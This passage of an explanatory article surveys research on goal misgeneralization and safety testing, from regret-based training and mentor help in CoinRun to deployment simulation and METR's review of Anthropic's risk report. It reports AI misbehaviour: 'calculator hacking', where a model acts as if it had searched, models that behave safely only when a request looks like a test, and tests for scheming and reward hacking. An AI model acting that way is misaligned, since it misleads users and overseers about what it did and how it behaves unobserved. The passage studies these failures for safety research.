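| Task | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by ordinary training |
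|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Reach the cheese in a maze with a dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Open chests with keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in levels that didn't distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, and they skilfully pursued the proxy goal in the others. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish task. A 2% share was enough in CoinRun, so developers can't rely on one safe percentage for every environment.

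The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the first task, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact solutions did best and remained robust in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

Without exact solutions, ACCEL failed badly on the task with keys and chests, doing worse than ordinary training. The cause seems to be the estimate of the best return. Suppose a mouse could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. The program treats one chest as the best possible result, calculates a regret close to zero, and drops a level the mouse needs to practise. Chests were scarce in this task's distinguishing levels, so the mouse rarely got lucky enough to correct the estimate.

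The adversaries also performed poorly when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, and the simpler one could not help when there were none. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original training levels were all non-distinguishing.

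### What the guarantee assumes

The approach requires a way to create distinguishing situations, even if nobody can recognise them in advance. This is easy in a maze, possible in a good simulator, and harder for a medical system whose training data come from a few hospitals. Collecting data from more hospitals would help, and it could also widen the robustness window, the range of data-set sizes in which a network prefers the robust rule.

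The reward also has to be correct in those situations, but designers are most likely to get it wrong in unusual cases, as may have happened with InstructGPT's advice on robbing a grocery store. An adversary could make such an error worse. If the reward is wrong in a rare situation, a well-behaved agent appears to have high regret there, so the adversary keeps selecting that situation, and training removes the good behaviour.

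With a weak adversary, the guarantee is looser but still holds. If the levels the adversary finds have a regret up to 0.1 below the true maximum, the possible shortfall in the earlier example rises from 0.02 to 0.12. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will also be better adversaries. But even when an adversary finds a situation that reveals a mismatch, someone still has to judge correctly what the agent should have done in it.

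Even with perfect training, the guarantee covers only the levels that the designers included. If the cheese is the only yellow object in every maze, a mouse that seeks yellow things has zero regret, and the theorem doesn't apply to a kitchen that also contains lemons. The choice of levels is therefore an assumption about the world, as a learner's inductive bias is.

Including as many situations as possible in training makes it more likely that they cover deployment, but it can weaken the guarantee if the agent can't see everything. Suppose some levels have two identical doors with cheese behind one of them, and the mouse can open only one. It can do no better than choose at random, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.5. A policy within 0.02 of this value can have a regret of up to 0.52 in any level, so the guarantee allows a mouse that loses 0.5 by ignoring cheese in plain view.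 Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement of the objective that could solve this problem.

### Describing the goal in words

Another way to separate the goals is to tell the agent which one to pursue. In a 2023 master's thesis, Giulio Starace investigated whether task descriptions in ordinary language could bias an agent towards the intended goal. The agent receives the description as part of its input and learns to pursue the goal described.

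Describing the goal to an agent doesn't help if the agent can earn the full reward while ignoring the description. For example, if every training level comes with the instruction "get the coin" and the coin is always at the right end, the agent can run right every time. Varying the instructions gives the agent a reason to use them, but only if levels that look alike require different behaviour under different instructions. An agent that has learned from a large amount of text might also understand "coin" well enough to favour the intended goal from the start.

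The evidence from language models is mixed. A description can change what a model learns from the same answers, since broad misalignment mostly didn't appear when users requested insecure code for teaching. But several models still learned to choose A on maths questions, even though they could read the questions.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using a language model's feedback during training. This feedback could cover situations that the original reward doesn't, but the language model's own learned biases then help determine the agent's goal.

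### Asking for help

When developers can't create distinguishing situations in advance, an agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They moved the coin after training, as in the original experiment, but at any step the agent could let an expert choose its next action. The expert was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places.

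At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take, such as when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. All five versions of this rule worked better than giving the agent no help. But the agent usually asked only when it reached the far wall, often after passing the coin. An agent with the wrong goal can be certain about its next action, so uncertainty about actions is a poor sign of uncertainty about goals.

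The researchers then trained an anomaly detector, which learns what normal training levels look like and flags anything too different. They tried one version on the raw images and another on the agent's internal representation of them. Both did better than the rules based on uncertainty, though the raw-image version only barely did.

Asking the expert for help at random worked about as well as using the anomaly detectors and significantly better than using the rules based on uncertainty. This is probably because an agent that asks at random also asks early in the level, when the expert can still guide it to the coin.

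To see how much better a rule for requesting help could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules with access to the test levels, which a real developer would not have. Both did far better than requesting help at random. The rule that used the images triggered a request for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and in none when it was absent. The rule that used only the agent's internal representation triggered requests less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to request help near ledges, where coins often were.

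This suggests that the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin, which fits what Langosco and colleagues found about their agent's critic. During training, the agent didn't need to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, so it may have lacked the information that should have prompted it to ask for help. The inductive bias probe, which tests which situations a model treats alike, might reveal this gap before deployment, but only if someone thought to include the coin in the test.

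The experiment measured how often the agent asked for help but did not account for the value of the expert's time. It also assumed that the expert already knew what to do in the new levels. A human supervisor might know this in CoinRun, but not necessarily in a task that people find hard to judge.

### Tests that resemble deployment

However developers train a system, the situations they test it in affect what they can conclude. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the mid-20th century that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. A study of a thousand randomly chosen people doing one artificial task supports conclusions about people in general, but only on that task. His principle of representative design requires the situations in a study to be a fair sample of those the researcher wants to generalise to. In one of his studies, he interrupted a student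 at irregular times during her day and had her estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

Many safety tests for language models deliberately depart from this principle. Evaluators write difficult prompts or reuse ones that made earlier models misbehave, because a random sample of conversations would contain few failures. These tests can show that a failure is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it will happen.

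Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried something closer to Brunswik's design in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next response, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the rate of each kind to forecast how often it would occur after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series.

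For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the real rates. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's set of challenging prompts on the 13 cases that both could predict and in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

A simpler method did much better. It used the recency heuristic from the flu study, predicting that each kind of misbehaviour would be exactly as common as under the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in eight of 11 cases. Safety testing matters most in such cases, since the heuristic can never predict a change.

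The largest error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors remained when the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own later conversations, so the main cause was a difference between the simulated and real systems, such as how tools behaved, rather than the choice of conversations. Without this difference, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A representative sample of requests is therefore not enough if the system responds to the model differently in the test.

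Deployment conditions are particularly hard to reproduce for agents, because their later steps depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses of tools in coding tasks, and gave it the original records and code. Another model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitator had none of this material. OpenAI recommends that tests of long-running agents match the length of real tasks. After incidents with one such model, OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from the failures, so the first examples came from use rather than testing.

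OpenAI and other developers generally can't share private conversations with outside evaluators. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The public collection is still useful for ordinary chats, but old chats contain little evidence about how agents behave.

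A representative sample is also a poor way to find rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Evaluators can include more of the riskier conversations and correct for this when they estimate the failure rate. For example, if risky conversations make up 1% of real use but 50% of the test, each failure among them should get a weight of one-fiftieth in the estimated rate for real use. But this works only if evaluators know which conversations are risky, and they still can't sample a kind of request that nobody has made yet.

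### When a model recognises the test

A test with realistic requests can still differ from deployment in a way the model can detect. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. They also checked how often its original reasoning mentioned the way its work would be overseen or scored.

| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentioned oversight |
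|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | almost 100% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in tests and in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what would be expected from models that behave well only when watched.

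The gap was largest for models that most often misstated the test's purpose. In a further experiment, telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. A model that misjudges the purpose is solving a different problem from the one the evaluators intended, so its score may be a poor predictor of its behaviour elsewhere.

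Tests can also make models look better than they are. Some of the models in IBM's games learned to behave safely only when a request looked like a test. The minimax-regret guarantee wouldn't help against such a model, because it covers deployment only if the training levels included situations that the model couldn't tell apart from deployment.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also have to decide what their tests imply about the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its own models was low. Part of its argument is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that nobody has noticed. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of how Anthropic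 trained the current models, and tests of those models.

By Brunswik's standard, each kind of evidence comes from one set of situations but is used to draw a conclusion about another. Experience with earlier models is a good guide only if new ones don't suddenly develop different tendencies, and tests are only if models behave in much the same way when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic lists both concerns among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that some misalignment appears only in certain contexts and is harder to find than expected.

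In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason for considering the risk low will therefore weaken as models become more capable, even if the test results stay the same.

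The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine the argument but not choose their own test situations. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Examples found only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

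Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model would probably pass too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes a set of tests. If a misaligned model would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 8%. If a misaligned model would pass 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%.

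Developers can estimate how sensitive their tests are by checking whether the tests detect a known fault. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but this was a single, fairly common behaviour. Developers can also deliberately train a fault into a model and see whether evaluators find it. The result applies to natural faults only if they resemble the planted one, which is hard to check for faults nobody has found yet.
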